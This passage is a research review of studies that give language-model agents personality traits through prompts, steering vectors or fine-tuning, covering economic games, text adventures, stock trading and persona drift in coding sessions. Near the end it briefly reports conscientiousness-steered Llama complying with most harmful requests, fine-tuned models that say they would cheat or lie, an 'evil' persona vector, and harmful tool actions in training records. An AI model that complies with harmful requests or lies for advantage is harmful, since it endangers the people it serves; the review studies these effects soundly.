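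Feng, Fang and Evans (2026), in *The Illusion of Debiasing*, tested whether personas preserve these combinations. They gave GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-V3.2 personas that set each of the six HEXACO traits to high, low or unspecified, then had the models answer a 100-item questionnaire. All three models generally followed instructions about a single trait. Feng and colleagues then compared the 15 correlations between pairs of traits with the same correlations in 500 people from five countries and regions.

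Trait correlations from two human samples agreed at 0.558. DeepSeek's correlations agreed with the human ones at 0.432, fairly close to that benchmark, while Llama's agreed at only 0.056. GPT-4o-mini got the direction of the relationships right 69% of the time, about as often as a second human sample would (72%).

This comparison isn't entirely fair to the models, because the researchers assigned high and low levels independently, whereas people's traits arrive already correlated. Feng and colleagues therefore also measured how much each other trait changed when a persona changed one trait:

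$$\text{coupling}_{k \to j} = \frac{\text{change in trait } j}{\text{change in trait } k}$$

Each coupling was compared with the corresponding slope among 25,914 people. For personas low in a trait, the other traits shifted in roughly the same directions as in people in all three models, with a cosine similarity of about 0.55 (1 would be a perfect match in direction). For personas high in a trait, the similarity fell to about zero for Llama, −0.11 for DeepSeek and −0.29 for GPT-4o-mini.

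A high persona may barely change a trait that is already high by default, and dividing by that small change can inflate the couplings. The high-conscientiousness persona moved Llama's conscientiousness score by only 0.008 standard deviations, and Feng and colleagues excluded it. The same difference between high and low personas appeared in a check without the division, so the division doesn't seem to have created it. However, the scores come from questionnaire answers, and nobody has shown that the personas have the same side effects on a model's decisions.

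### Neurotic agents that changed strategy less

A model that reproduces the human correlation between one trait and behaviour may not do so for another trait, even in the same task. In *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors*, Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026) placed 100 agents run by Gemini 2.0 Flash on a two-dimensional plane called a social particle swarm. At each of 500 steps, each agent moved and chose whether to cooperate with its neighbours in a prisoner's dilemma. The agent's prompt gave its Big Five scores as numbers from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the human average, and asked it to explain its decisions in terms of its personality and past interactions.

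When agents remembered one earlier interaction with each neighbour, agreeable agents cooperated more (a correlation of 0.55) and moved less (−0.22), while extraverted agents moved more (0.58). In an earlier experiment with people on the same kind of plane, agreeable participants also moved less, and formed clusters, while extraverted participants also moved more. Neurotic participants switched often between cooperating and defecting, but neurotic agents switched slightly less than other agents.

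Hishiki and colleagues suggest that the model tries to limit its losses where a person would experiment. Neurotic agents may also have switched less because they rarely cooperated. An agent that cooperates at random with probability $p$ switches in $2p(1-p)$ of its steps on average, which is 38% at this condition's average cooperation rate of 26%, and 18% at a rate of 10%. Comparing agents with similar cooperation rates would show whether neuroticism has any further effect on switching.

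The correlation of 0.55 also isn't comparable to the human ceiling of 0.26, because each agent's cooperation rate covers 500 steps, which averages out much of the noise that would affect a single decision.

Giving agents personality scores also changed how much they cooperated overall. Agents that remembered one interaction cooperated 83.4% of the time without the scores and 26.0% with them, even though the scores averaged 0.5. Hishiki and colleagues attribute the drop to distrust spreading from the less agreeable and more neurotic agents. Giving every agent a score of exactly 0.5 would show how much of the drop comes from differences between agents and how much from mentioning personality at all.

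### Human-like costs and benefits

Personality traits help people in some tasks and hinder them in others. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, looked for the same trade-offs in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They wrote pairs of opposite reactions to the same situation, used a sparse autoencoder to find one feature for each Big Five trait, and strengthened or reversed that feature while the model worked. Most of the features separated the opposite reactions about as well after rewording, so these features don't depend on a few particular words.

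On SocialEval, a benchmark of interpersonal abilities, strengthening extraversion improved expressive skill but hurt attention to detail. Strengthening neuroticism improved creative skill and social warmth but weakened rule-following and goal pursuit. Agreeableness helped with managing anger but hurt some tasks that called for self-direction. Zhang and colleagues say these patterns agree with research on human personality.

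That agreement is hard to assess because no people took the same tests, and the researchers compared the results with a large literature that supports many patterns. Higher social warmth, for instance, isn't an obvious consequence of neuroticism. The openness result adds to the doubt because the feature hardly affected openness in a separate test where the model advised people in realistic situations. The model chose the more open option 52.1% of the time by default, 54.4% with the feature strengthened and 51.6% with it reversed. Yet Zhang and colleagues treat the changes the feature caused on SocialEval as typical of openness. A stronger test would list the expected gains and losses for each trait beforehand and count how many appear.

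### Matching a population or a person

A group of agents can resemble a human population even if no single agent resembles anyone in it. Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino (2025), in *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics*, gave 1,000 agents the measured characteristics of 1,000 real people. These were 21 economic tendencies, such as altruism, trust and patience, along with age, gender and a few other details. This narrowed the gap between GPT-4o's and people's patterns of play in an ultimatum game by 69% for accepting offers but only 18% for making them.

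The characteristics came from one group of people and the human game data from another, so Kitadai and colleagues couldn't check whether an agent given one person's characteristics made the same choices as that person. They recommend collecting both from the same participants.

Yeh and colleagues tried something closer to matching models with individual people, using 25 turns by human players of the cooperative board game *Pandemic*. They varied how much weight two small Gemma 3 models gave to tactical information and to messages from the other player, which is a decision-making style rather than a Big Five trait. The best settings predicted the players' moves only slightly better than the unadjusted models did. When the smaller model chose among three candidate moves, none of the reported settings did better than no adjustment.

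## Separating traits from instructions and story framing

One prompt Han and colleagues used to make models agreeable contains the line "I'm agreeable, cooperative, empathetic." If a model with this prompt picks the move labelled "cooperate" in the prisoner's dilemma, it may only be following the prompt, like the gambling personas whose prompts included a goal for risk-taking.

The story around a task can also produce the choice. An agent that shares in a game about friends might have shared without a persona, and a persona that changes the agent's choices in that story might have no effect in a story about business.

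### The story without a persona

Models respond to the story even when the payoffs stay the same. *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023) found that a game's structure mattered little to GPT-3.5 compared with its context. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) compares two framings of four games across three models, and estimates that a story about sharing with friends raises cooperation by about 31 percentage points over a business story. This estimate is rough because the paper reconstructed other studies' published rates and shrank the effects by 30% as a precaution.

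*GT-HarmBench* (2026) removed the story and presented 490 prisoner's dilemmas as payoffs alone. The vast majority of models defected. People are also sensitive to framing in this game, according to research reviewed in *Framing the Game* (2025). Because framing affects models' choices, a persona study that uses only one story can't show how much of the behaviour came from the persona.

### Three investigations with the same actions

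In *The Story Shapes the Agent*, Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026) compared the two influences directly. They built three text games with the same four-stage structure. In one, a student on a tropical island traces a disease outbreak. In another, a support engineer looks for the cause of an IT fault, and in the third, a detective solves a diamond theft in a Victorian mansion. At every turn the agent picks from a menu of four kinds of action: reading a document, talking to a character, running a test or moving to another location.

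The ten personas describe learning styles rather than Big Five traits. The "social collaborative" learner, for example, prefers conversation, and the "big-picture" learner skims the details. Each persona played seven scenarios three times in every game on Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B, for 1,890 sessions in all.

Wang and colleagues measured each influence by its share of the variance in behaviour. For the story, this is

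$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_i \left(\bar y_{\text{story}(i)} - \bar y\right)^2}{\sum_i \left(y_i - \bar y\right)^2}$$

where $y_i$ is a measurement from session $i$, $\bar y$ is the average over all sessions, and $\bar y_{\text{story}(i)}$ is the average over sessions with the same story as session $i$. The invented numbers below give the percentage of an agent's actions that consist of reading.

| | Disease story | IT story | Average |
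|---|---|---|---|
| Careful persona | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| Sociable persona | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| Average | 25% | 65% | 45% |

The four cells are 15, 25, 25 and 15 points from the overall average, and the squares of these distances add up to 1,700. Both story averages are 20 points from the overall average, which accounts for 4 × 20² = 1,600 of that total, or 94%. Both persona averages are 5 points away, which accounts for the other 4 × 5² = 100, or 6%. The story changes reading by four times as many points as the persona (40 against 10) but explains 16 times as much variance, because variance is calculated from squared differences.

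In the real games, the story explained 5 to 31 times as much variance as the persona in reading, talking and testing. Taking square roots, the story averages were about two to six times as spread out as the persona averages. The one exception was how often Llama moved between locations, where the persona explained slightly more (25% against 21%). GPT-4o's averages show how different the games looked:

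| Share of actions | Disease | IT | Mansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 24% | 58% | 39% |
| Talking | 29% | 6% | 18% |
| Testing | 6% | 7% | 19% |

All three models talked most in the disease game, read most in the IT game and tested most in the mansion.

### Habits from training text, or clues in different places

Wang and colleagues call these tendencies "narrative priors". They suggest that models learn them from training text, where doctors consult people, engineers read documentation and detectives run forensic tests. Two further experiments on GPT-4o support this. Before building a fourth game, set in a professional kitchen, they predicted that it would involve more talking than the average of the first three, and it did (21% against 18%). This was a lenient test, because the IT game had lowered that average. When they replaced the action verbs with codes such as ACTION_ALPHA, talking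 in the disease game rose from 31% to 52%, so the word "talk" didn't explain the model's preference for conversation, though this test had only seven sessions per game.

The games offer the same kinds of action, but an action may be more useful in one game than in another. In the IT game, agents that read more succeeded more often on all three models (correlations of 0.32 to 0.35), so that game's documents may hold more of the answers. Differences in behavior that seem to come from the story may therefore come partly from where the clues are.

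Wang and colleagues also claim that these habits hurt performance more often than not, but their figures don't support this. For each model, they correlated success with each game's favoured action. Of the nine correlations, four were significantly positive and three significantly negative.

Direct instructions didn't remove the differences between stories either. When the researchers told GPT-4o to make at least 60% of its actions one type, it took more actions of that type in eight of nine cases, but the share still differed by 17 to 27 percentage points between games. An instruction to test more had no effect in the mansion game. Wang and colleagues argue that the detective story had already raised testing as far as it could go. But testing made up only about a fifth of the actions there, so the agent may have run out of things to test.

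### What carries over to another story

A persona's effect can transfer perfectly between stories and still explain a small share of the variance. In the invented table, the careful persona reads 10 points more than the sociable one in both stories, but the persona explains only 6% of the variance.

Within a single game, success rates ranged from 0% to 100% across the real personas. To test whether the personas' effects carried over between games, Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise the ten personas from their behaviour in one game, then tried it on another. It was right 10.4% of the time, against 10% for guessing.

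This test is too harsh. With the invented numbers, a classifier trained on the IT story would learn that 70% reading means careful and 60% means sociable. It would then call both personas in the disease story sociable, because both read so little. The real classifier made a similar mistake, labelling between 71% and 97% of sessions as the social learner in four of the six pairings of training game and test game.

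A second measure, the behavioural consistency index, avoids the problem by comparing each persona with the others in the same game:

$$\text{BCI}_p = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{g<h} \text{corr}\!\left(\hat b_p^{(g)},\, \hat b_p^{(h)}\right)$$

Here $\hat b_p^{(g)}$ is persona $p$'s profile in game $g$, which consists of 16 measures of behaviour, each in standard deviations from that game's average. The index averages the correlations between profiles over the three pairs of games. A value of 1 means the persona differs from the others in the same way in every story, and 0 means its behaviour in one story does not predict its behaviour in another. The social learner had the highest average across models, 0.44, and the big-picture learner had the lowest, −0.13.

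### Removing the words for actions

Wang and colleagues attribute the social learner's consistency to behavioural anchors, meaning words in its description that point to an available action. The description mentions "conversation" and "discussion", and talking is one of the four actions the model can choose. They rewrote the description without those words, saying instead that the social learner "values collaborative epistemic exchange and dialogic sense-making", and ran 63 sessions with each version on GPT-4o.

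| | Original | Without action words |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency, disease and IT | −0.23 | −0.18 |
| Consistency, disease and mansion | 0.13 | −0.02 |
| Consistency, IT and mansion | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Average consistency | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Extra talking in disease game (standard deviations) | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Extra talking in IT game | 0.88 | 0.34 |
| Extra talking in mansion game | 0.72 | 0.15 |

The fall from 0.22 to 0.01 is the 95% reduction reported in the paper's abstract. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 0.04 to 0.38, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. For this persona on GPT-4o, the original wording produced most of the consistency.

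However, the original persona's consistency score of 0.22 was already within the range of chance. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the persona labels at random, 5% of the shuffles scored above 0.33. Removing the words would have been a more demanding test on Llama, where the same persona scored 0.80. Even without the words, the rewritten persona still talked more than average in all three games, and kept between a fifth and two fifths of the original's extra talking.

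The rewritten description no longer names an action, but it also uses jargon that makes it hard to read. Either change, or both, may explain why GPT-4o responded less. Testing a plain sentence such as "You feel lost until you know how others see a problem" would separate these explanations, because it is easy to understand and names none of the available actions.

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a persona that wants to "examine each available resource once". Its consistency fell by 57%, from 0.86 to 0.37, so a substantial part of it remained. The 0.86 is puzzling because the same persona scored about zero on GPT-4o in the main comparison.

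For the other eight personas, the evidence is only correlational and partly circular. Wang and colleagues call a measure an anchor if a persona differs from the average in the same direction on it in all three games, and the number of anchors explains 65% of the variation in consistency. But a persona that differs in the same direction everywhere will have correlated profiles almost by definition. The number of action words in a persona's description did not significantly predict how well it transferred. The "quick intuitive" learner, who skims and moves on, has none of the listed action words in its description but still ranked second for consistency.

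A persona can therefore produce the same behaviour in different stories by naming an action, but it can also do so through a general manner, such as haste. This does not settle whether agreeableness would keep its effect without the word "cooperative". Qiu's personality types still differed in cooperation without that word, although their names may still evoke it.

### Three ways to describe a taste for risk

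Okada and colleagues compared descriptions that differ in how closely they approach the measured choice. Their agents, all run on Llama 3.3 70B, forage at one of nine locations. Location $x$ pays $x^2$ points, but the chance that a predator attacks, which costs 10 points, also rises with $x$. The agents have to learn these chances over 120 rounds. The researchers then find the value of $\theta$ that best explains an agent's choices, assuming that it values a location at

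$$Q(x) = V(x)\,(x^2)^{\theta} - \big(1 - V(x)\big)\,10^{\theta}$$

where $V(x)$ is the agent's learned estimate that the location is safe. At $\theta = 1$ the agent goes by expected points. Lower values mean risk aversion and higher ones risk-seeking. The average was 0.65 for agents without a persona and 0.74 for people.

Okada and colleagues tried three kinds of wording, each at five levels from cautious to bold, with ten agents per level.

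| Wording | Example | Rank correlation of level with $\theta$ | Range of average $\theta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Five statements | – | 0.88 | 0.07 to 0.92 |
| Direct risk label | "You are a moderately risk-tolerant person" | 0.93 | 0.00 to 1.35 |
| Stated intention | "When a choice involves risk, you lean toward the bolder option" | 0.92 | 0.00 to 1.34 |

All three put the agents in roughly the right order. The Big Five statements covered less than two thirds of the range, and no level made agents risk-seeking on average. Similarly, Hartley and colleagues' trait adjectives never made GPT-4o risk-seeking about gains.

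A Big Five statement leaves the model to infer what such a person would do near a predator. The risk label makes this easier by naming the quality that $\theta$ measures, and the stated intention leaves almost nothing to infer. "You lean toward the bolder option" is phrased as a description of a person, but it specifies the choice about as clearly as "choose the bolder option" would. Okada and colleagues took this wording from the theory of planned behaviour, whose questions also predict an act best when they specify it. The stated intention did no better than the risk label, so adding an intention seems to gain nothing once the prompt has named the quality being measured.

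The agents also followed some intentions more rigidly than the wording required. In a larger test, with 50 agents per statement, every agent that "leaned" toward the safer option stayed at the safest location in every round. This behavior, called action collapse, makes the direct wordings look better in the comparison than they should. An agent that never leaves location 1 provides almost no information about how it trades reward against risk, so its fitted $\theta$ of zero is only the scale's minimum.

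Other statements had effects quite different from their literal meaning. One persona's statement described choosing the highest average payoff and weighing gains and losses evenly, which corresponds to $\theta = 1$. The fitted value was 0.33, and Okada and colleagues later used this persona as their risk-averse character. It earned 7.7 points per round, about half the bold persona's 14.7. The model apparently followed a direction ("bolder" or "safer") more easily than a goal that requires calculation.

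Okada and colleagues' second reason for preferring stated intentions is that the Big Five statements also changed how the agents learned. But the fitted learning rate varied under all three wordings, and it varied least under the Big Five statements.

### Turning a persona into settings

*Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?* (Licato, Steinle and Hollis, 2025) seems to show that personas need translating into concrete rules before they change behaviour. The study used PERIL, a board game of world conquest modelled loosely on Risk. Before the game, the model gave weights from 0 to 100 to rules such as attacking when it has at least twice the enemy's units. A program, not the model, then chose each move by scoring the legal moves with these weights and drawing one at random, favouring higher scores.

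The model set the weights in one of two ways. In the direct method, it read the persona and the list of rules and wrote the weights. In the inventory method, it answered a questionnaire in character, and a fixed key converted the answers into weights. Fifty personas, including a retired intelligence officer and a giggling child, then played one another. GPT-4o mini had already rated how much each sounded like a strategic thinker.

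When GPT-4o set the weights, the correlation between these ratings and skill at the game was 0.49 and 0.40 in two inventory tournaments, but only 0.08 and 0.05 in two direct tournaments. Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Small showed a broadly similar difference, while the results for Llama 3 8B were weaker and less consistent. Licato and colleagues conclude that asking a model to act in character may not be enough to produce realistic differences in decisions.

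Of the two methods, the questionnaire produced weights closer to what one would expect from the persona descriptions. But both methods turned the persona into explicit weights, and the model never picked its own moves, so the experiment can't show whether persona effects depend on using explicit weights.

The direct weights did affect play. Rankings from the two direct tournaments correlated at 0.52, compared with 0.28 for the two inventory tournaments, so the direct players differed from one another more reliably, but not in the way the ratings predicted. Part of the interpretation was also built into the inventory, which supplied behavioural anchors that the personas lacked. One item reads "I prefer to spread my influence to less contested or peripheral regions", which is a plan for a game of conquest rather than a personality trait, and the researchers decided which rules each answer would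 favour.

### New wordings and longer descriptions

A persona that changes choices under one prompt may do something different under the next. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, tested 57 attributes, from risk tolerance to sleep quality, on open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They changed one attribute at a time and recorded how far the model's preference between two answers moved:

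$$d = \log\frac{p(A \mid P_1)}{p(B \mid P_1)} - \log\frac{p(A \mid P_2)}{p(B \mid P_2)}$$

If a bold persona $P_1$ picks answer A 60% of the time and a cautious persona $P_2$ picks it 40%, $d$ is 0.81. Zhou and colleagues compared these effects before and after instruction training, and fitted multipliers for how much training strengthened or weakened each attribute. They then checked whether the multipliers still predicted the effects when the prompt or model changed.

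Rewording the prompt, which included describing the persona in the third person, made the old multipliers less useful, and new ones predicted better in all six models tested. When only the worked examples in the prompt changed, the old multipliers still helped in four of the six models. The multipliers transferred poorly between models. In 40 of 42 transfers, using another model's pattern of multipliers and adjusting its overall strength predicted worse than using the same multiplier for every attribute.

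These differences are fairly subtle. In OLMo-3, the clearest case, separate multipliers removed only about 8% of the squared error that a single multiplier left. Still, the relative strength of different traits has to be measured again for a new model or a new phrasing.

Additional information about the person made a much larger difference. Zhou and colleagues inserted single trait statements into long synthetic profiles, or replaced one field of a profile. The effects shrank to between 2% and 10% of their size in isolation in models without instruction training, and to about 9% to 13% in the instruction-trained models for which they report figures. An experiment whose whole persona is "You accept moderate risk" could therefore overstate how much the same sentence would affect an agent with a page of biography. The rest of the profile may compete with the trait, or a single sentence may simply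 have less influence in a longer prompt. Zhou and colleagues' experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Which of two competing cues has more influence also depends on the model. Zhou and colleagues paired a country, the United States or India, with a preference that was either relevant or irrelevant to the question. Before instruction training, the country's effect in Qwen2.5 was 98% as large with a relevant preference as with an irrelevant one. After training, it was only 47% as large. Training also lowered this percentage in Qwen3 and Tülu 3, but raised it in Qwen3.5.

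### Traits partly consist of acts

Requiring every persona to avoid all mention of behaviour would be unreasonable, because psychologists also describe people's traits through typical acts. The questionnaire in *An Existential-Humanistic View of Personality Change* includes items on being talkative and doing a thorough job. *Personality traits, workers' age, and job satisfaction* uses a questionnaire that divides agreeableness into cooperativeness and politeness. *Resting-State Functional Brain Connectivity Best Predicts the Personality Dimension of Openness* recounts that researchers recovered the Big Five from behavioural descriptions as well as adjectives. On this view, "cooperative" doesn't contaminate a description of agreeableness, because cooperation is part of what agreeableness means.

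That is a good reason not to dismiss a result just because the prompt and the task share a word. But when a person agrees that they are cooperative, they are summing up years of behaviour, so the answer mostly reflects a disposition they already had, and shared wording can inflate the correlation. In a prompt, the word comes before the behaviour and may itself make the model cooperate, so the overlap can create a correlation that would not otherwise exist.

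The overlap is legitimate if the effect reaches beyond the acts that the prompt names. Researchers could test this with the two halves of agreeableness by describing an agent only as polite and measuring whether it cooperates more, then describing it only as cooperative and measuring its politeness. They could compare each effect with how the two halves are related in people. If describing the agent as polite also made it more cooperative, it would be fair to treat "cooperative" as one part of a broader trait. If cooperation changed only when the prompt mentioned it, "cooperative" would be better described as an instruction. Lulla and colleagues came close to such a test with their narcissistic training set, which changed answers to moral dilemmas even though most of its statements concern vanity.

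Models can extend a trait description beyond its words, sometimes too far. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026), an invented trait defined only by how much outcomes vary also changed DeepSeek-V4-Flash's choices of fonts, icons and wallpaper, about five times as much as a version of the trait with a limited scope did. Word-matching is a poor explanation, because the invented trait had no stereotype from ordinary usage and its definition named none of these choices. But a person's attitude to variable outcomes has no obvious connection to their choice of wallpaper. Evidence for a trait therefore has to show that unrelated choices stay the same as well as that relevant ones change.

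### Whether steering and fine-tuning avoid the problem

Steering leaves no trait description in the context for the model to match with an option, but the description still shapes the data used to build the vector. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) derives its "evil" vector from passages about a character called Alex, who deliberately causes suffering in one version and devotes every action to human wellbeing in the other. The paper uses different questions to build and evaluate a vector, which guards against a vector that works only on familiar questions. The vector can still encode the conduct in the passages, which was also the weakness of Sun and Zhang's altruism vector.

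Zhang and colleagues reduced the influence of the story by contrasting opposite reactions to the same situation and testing the result on different situations. But the reactions are still actions, and some may resemble the behaviour in the test.

*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports that the effects of its Big Five vectors depended strongly on context and that explicit personality cues in the prompt consistently overrode them. In some settings, such as customer service, the model's behavior was hard to shift with either prompts or vectors.

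Steering with a vector avoids describing the trait in the prompt, but it doesn't guarantee that the vector captures the trait. When Li and colleagues steered Llama toward conscientiousness and agreeableness, it complied with most harmful requests, so it wasn't behaving like a careful person.

Fine-tuning has this problem when the training text states the behaviour being measured, such as when a model learns to say that it would cheat and then plays a game that rewards lying. The tool-use experiment in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* is more informative. It removed the harmful actions from the records, much as one might remove anchor words from a prompt, and this made no meaningful difference. The model can't simply have copied the actions, though the remaining text may still have conveyed the same intentions.

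## Persistence over long tasks

Most experiments on induced traits cover one decision or a short series of them, and even Dubedy's slot-machine sessions ended after at most 50 rounds. An agent at work may run for days, so an induced trait has to keep shaping its decisions as new text fills the context. Researchers call it persona drift when a model moves away from its assigned or default character as an interaction grows longer.

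### Trading one stock for 102 days

In *THEATRON*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had four models trade Apple or Tesla stock on the 102 market days from 2 January to 30 May 2025. Each day the model read the price, recent news and passages from company filings, then chose BUY, HOLD or SELL. It played an overconfident trader, a loss-averse trader or a herding trader, who follows the crowd. Every combination of model, persona, stock and prompting method ran five times.

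If $c_t$ is the price on day $t$, the return from action $a_t$ is

$$r_t = g(a_t)\,\ln\frac{c_{t+1}}{c_t}$$

where $g$ is 1 for BUY, 0 for HOLD and −1 for SELL. Every position lasts one day, so HOLD means staying out of the market and SELL is a bet that the price will fall. The next prompt reports the previous action, its return and the running total.

This is a weaker test of memory than you might expect from 102 days. Each day's prompt repeats the persona and includes that day's evidence and the account summary, but no earlier messages, so old text never accumulates after the persona. In effect, the models make 102 short decisions, each connected to the last by only a line or two of feedback.

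### How a trader who always holds gets a perfect score

Wang and colleagues wanted runs with the same persona to resemble one another and runs with different personas to differ. They combined the two requirements in one ratio:

$$\text{B/W} = \frac{\text{average distance between runs with different personas}}{\text{average distance between runs with the same persona}}$$

The ratio was calculated once for actions and once for returns. For actions, the distance between two runs is the share of days on which their actions differed. For returns, it is the average gap between their running totals. A ratio of 1 means that changing the persona makes no more difference than rerunning the same persona.

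A loss-averse agent that holds on every day of all five runs looks perfectly stable because its runs never differ. If an overconfident agent buys every day, the two always disagree and the ratio becomes enormous. Yet each would have made the same choices if the news had been blank. This behavior is called action collapse, and it increases the ratio.

Action entropy helps detect it:

$$H = -\sum_{a} p_a \ln p_a$$

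Here $p_a$ is the share of days on which the agent chose action $a$. Always holding gives 0, holding on 80% of days and buying on the rest gives 0.50, and using all three actions equally gives the maximum of 1.10. A high value doesn't show good judgement, since an agent choosing at random would also score about 1.10.

Low entropy isn't always out of character either. If losses count twice as much as equal gains, a trader should bet only when it is more than two thirds sure of the direction, and the daily news may never justify that much confidence. Adding a few days with overwhelming evidence for one direction would show whether an agent that always holds is being cautious or ignoring the news.

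### Results by model and method

Wang and colleagues gave each model the persona description alone, with a worked example, or with an instruction to reason step by step. In the table, each pair of ratios lists Apple first and Tesla second, and the entropies are averages over both stocks.

| Model | Method | Return B/W | Action B/W | Entropy, overconfident | Entropy, loss-averse | Entropy, herding |
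|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | Description | 1.21, 1.78 | 2.89, 2.40 | 1.03 | 0.59 | 1.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Example | 3.40, 1.48 | 6.11, 4.10 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Reasoning | 3.06, 2.21 | 2.03, 2.31 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Description | 4.12, 3.14 | 4.63, 4.18 | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Example | 3.76, 6.74 | 11.15, 6.42 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
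| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Reasoning | 3.33, 2.69 | 3.88, 4.31 | 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-8B | Description | 2.61, 12.93 | 14.22, 12.46 | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-8B | Example | 4.03, 2.70 | 26.48, 14.88 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | 2.25, 2.60 | 18.52, 15.64 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-14B | Description | 4.42, 5.66 | 5.72, 12.23 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-14B | Example | 2.14, 3.12 | 4.95, 4.70 | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
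| Qwen3-14B | Reasoning | 3.55, 3.28 | 4.65, 7.51 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.81 |

The personas clearly changed what the models did. Given only the persona description, models acted significantly differently from a model without a persona in all 24 comparisons, and their returns differed significantly in 21. Overconfident agents held 22.5 to 96.5 percentage points less often than the same model without a persona. Herding agents followed the latest price movement 32.3 to 66.7 points more often.

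The herding result is close to instruction-following. The persona description includes "When sentiment is positive or prices are rising, you feel compelled to buy", and also has the trader sell when prices fall. The test counts how often the agent buys after a rise and sells after a fall. Rewording the persona didn't remove this problem, because the two alternative versions state the same rule.

Loss-averse agents had no such rule to follow, and their results were much less clear. Wang and colleagues expected them to hold more often after a loss than after a gain. This tendency was stronger than in agents without a persona in two of eight cases, and no difference was significant. The models may have misunderstood the actions, because the prompt doesn't explain that selling is a bet that the price will fall. The persona is described as "often exiting positions early", so a model could reasonably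 choose SELL to get out of the market. In a later period, when Apple rose 30.5%, loss-averse Qwen3-14B sold on 77.4% of days, while Qwen3-8B and GPT-5.4-mini held on more than 93%.

### Rigid agents and erratic ones

Gemini shows action collapse most clearly. When given an overconfident persona and asked to trade Tesla stock, it bought on all 102 days in all five runs, and every run returned −9.05%. Without a persona, the entropy of its actions was above 1, so the persona caused the collapse. The persona description doesn't call for optimism, and an overconfident trader who was pessimistic about the stock would have sold.

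Qwen3-8B held on 96.5% of days when it traded Apple without a persona, but it never held with an overconfident persona. Across the 20 combinations of model, method and stock in one analysis, lower action entropy went with higher return ratios (a correlation of −0.72), so the conditions that separated the personas best tended to be those in which agents varied their actions least.

By contrast, GPT-5.4-mini's five runs as an overconfident Apple trader returned anywhere from −27.3% to +11.7%. Wang and colleagues attribute this spread to the model's failure to keep a stable policy identity over time. However, the prompt gave the model almost no information about earlier days to be consistent with, and the sampling temperature of 1.0 added randomness to every choice. Returns also exaggerate small differences in behavior, because one different action on a volatile day shifts the running total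 for the rest of the run. Across all wordings of the personas, two runs of GPT-5.4-mini with the same persona chose differently on about 16% of days of Apple trading, compared with 48% for runs with different personas.

### What examples, reasoning and fine-tuning changed

The worked example showed a day with mixed news, on which the overconfident trader bought, the loss-averse one held and the herding one sold. With this example, the personas differed significantly in actions and returns for every model and stock. The agents didn't simply copy the example, since loss-averse agents bought on at most 5.2% of days even when Wang and colleagues used a good-news example in which every persona bought. But Gemini's overconfident trader kept buying every day.

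Step-by-step reasoning made returns vary less for some agents and more for others. For GPT-5.4-mini, it reduced the standard deviation of the overconfident trader's final return from 15.4 to 6.2 points on Apple and from 22.0 to 13.8 on Tesla. It increased the loss-averse trader's standard deviation on Tesla from 7.1 to 17.2.

Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on 2,202 trading decisions labelled by GPT-4.1-mini made the overconfident agent less repetitive, with entropy rising from 0.26 to 0.58. The loss-averse agent ended up holding every day, but this reflects the data more than the method, because 813 of the 816 labels for that trader were HOLD. Balanced labels would test more fairly whether training can produce a persona that responds to events.

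### Separation is not persistence

THEATRON doesn't compare early days with late ones, so it doesn't show whether the personas faded. Its ratios can stay high even if the personas fade. Suppose two traders behave differently for 20 days, build up a 10-point gap in their cumulative returns, and then make identical choices for the remaining 81 days. The gap stays at 10 points and averages about 9 points over the whole run, even though the personas had no effect on the traders' choices after day 20.

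Calculating the action distance separately for each block of 20 days would reveal any such decline, but there might not be one here, because the models are given their persona again every morning. A test of fading would need to give the persona once and let the conversation grow.

### Drift in coding sessions

*CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used conversations that grow over time, collected from 57 real working sessions with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI. The main session has 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps. Nobody had given the agents a personality, so the study tracks the default assistant character that developers train into a model and can't show how long an induced trait would last.

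To take a measurement, Ding and colleagues copied the session at some point, asked the copy an unrelated question and then discarded it, which left the original undisturbed. The main analysis used five questions, such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?" Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each answer from 0 to 3, where 3 is the cautious style of a standard assistant, which disclaims personal preferences. They then replaced the session with meaningless filler of the same length and asked again. The drift gap is

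$$\Delta = \text{score after filler} - \text{score after real session}$$

A positive gap means that the real session moved the model away from its usual style. In the main session, 17 of 23 models had a gap of at least 0.30. Among the models measured at all 12 points, gaps ranged from −0.15 for Command R7B to 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Nemotron Super 120B. Six of the models that drifted still answered questions such as "Who are you?" in close to their usual way, with an average gap of only 0.09.

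The figure of 9,643 steps needs some qualification. The models read only a window of about 30,000 characters from the session, although a check with complete histories gave similar results. Claude had also written the agent's side of the main session, so the other models were continuing a conversation they hadn't written.

### Early onset, and no reset from compaction

Most of the drift came early. Ding and colleagues tested four Claude models at closely spaced points near the start of the main session, with 25 questions at each point.

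| Agent step | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
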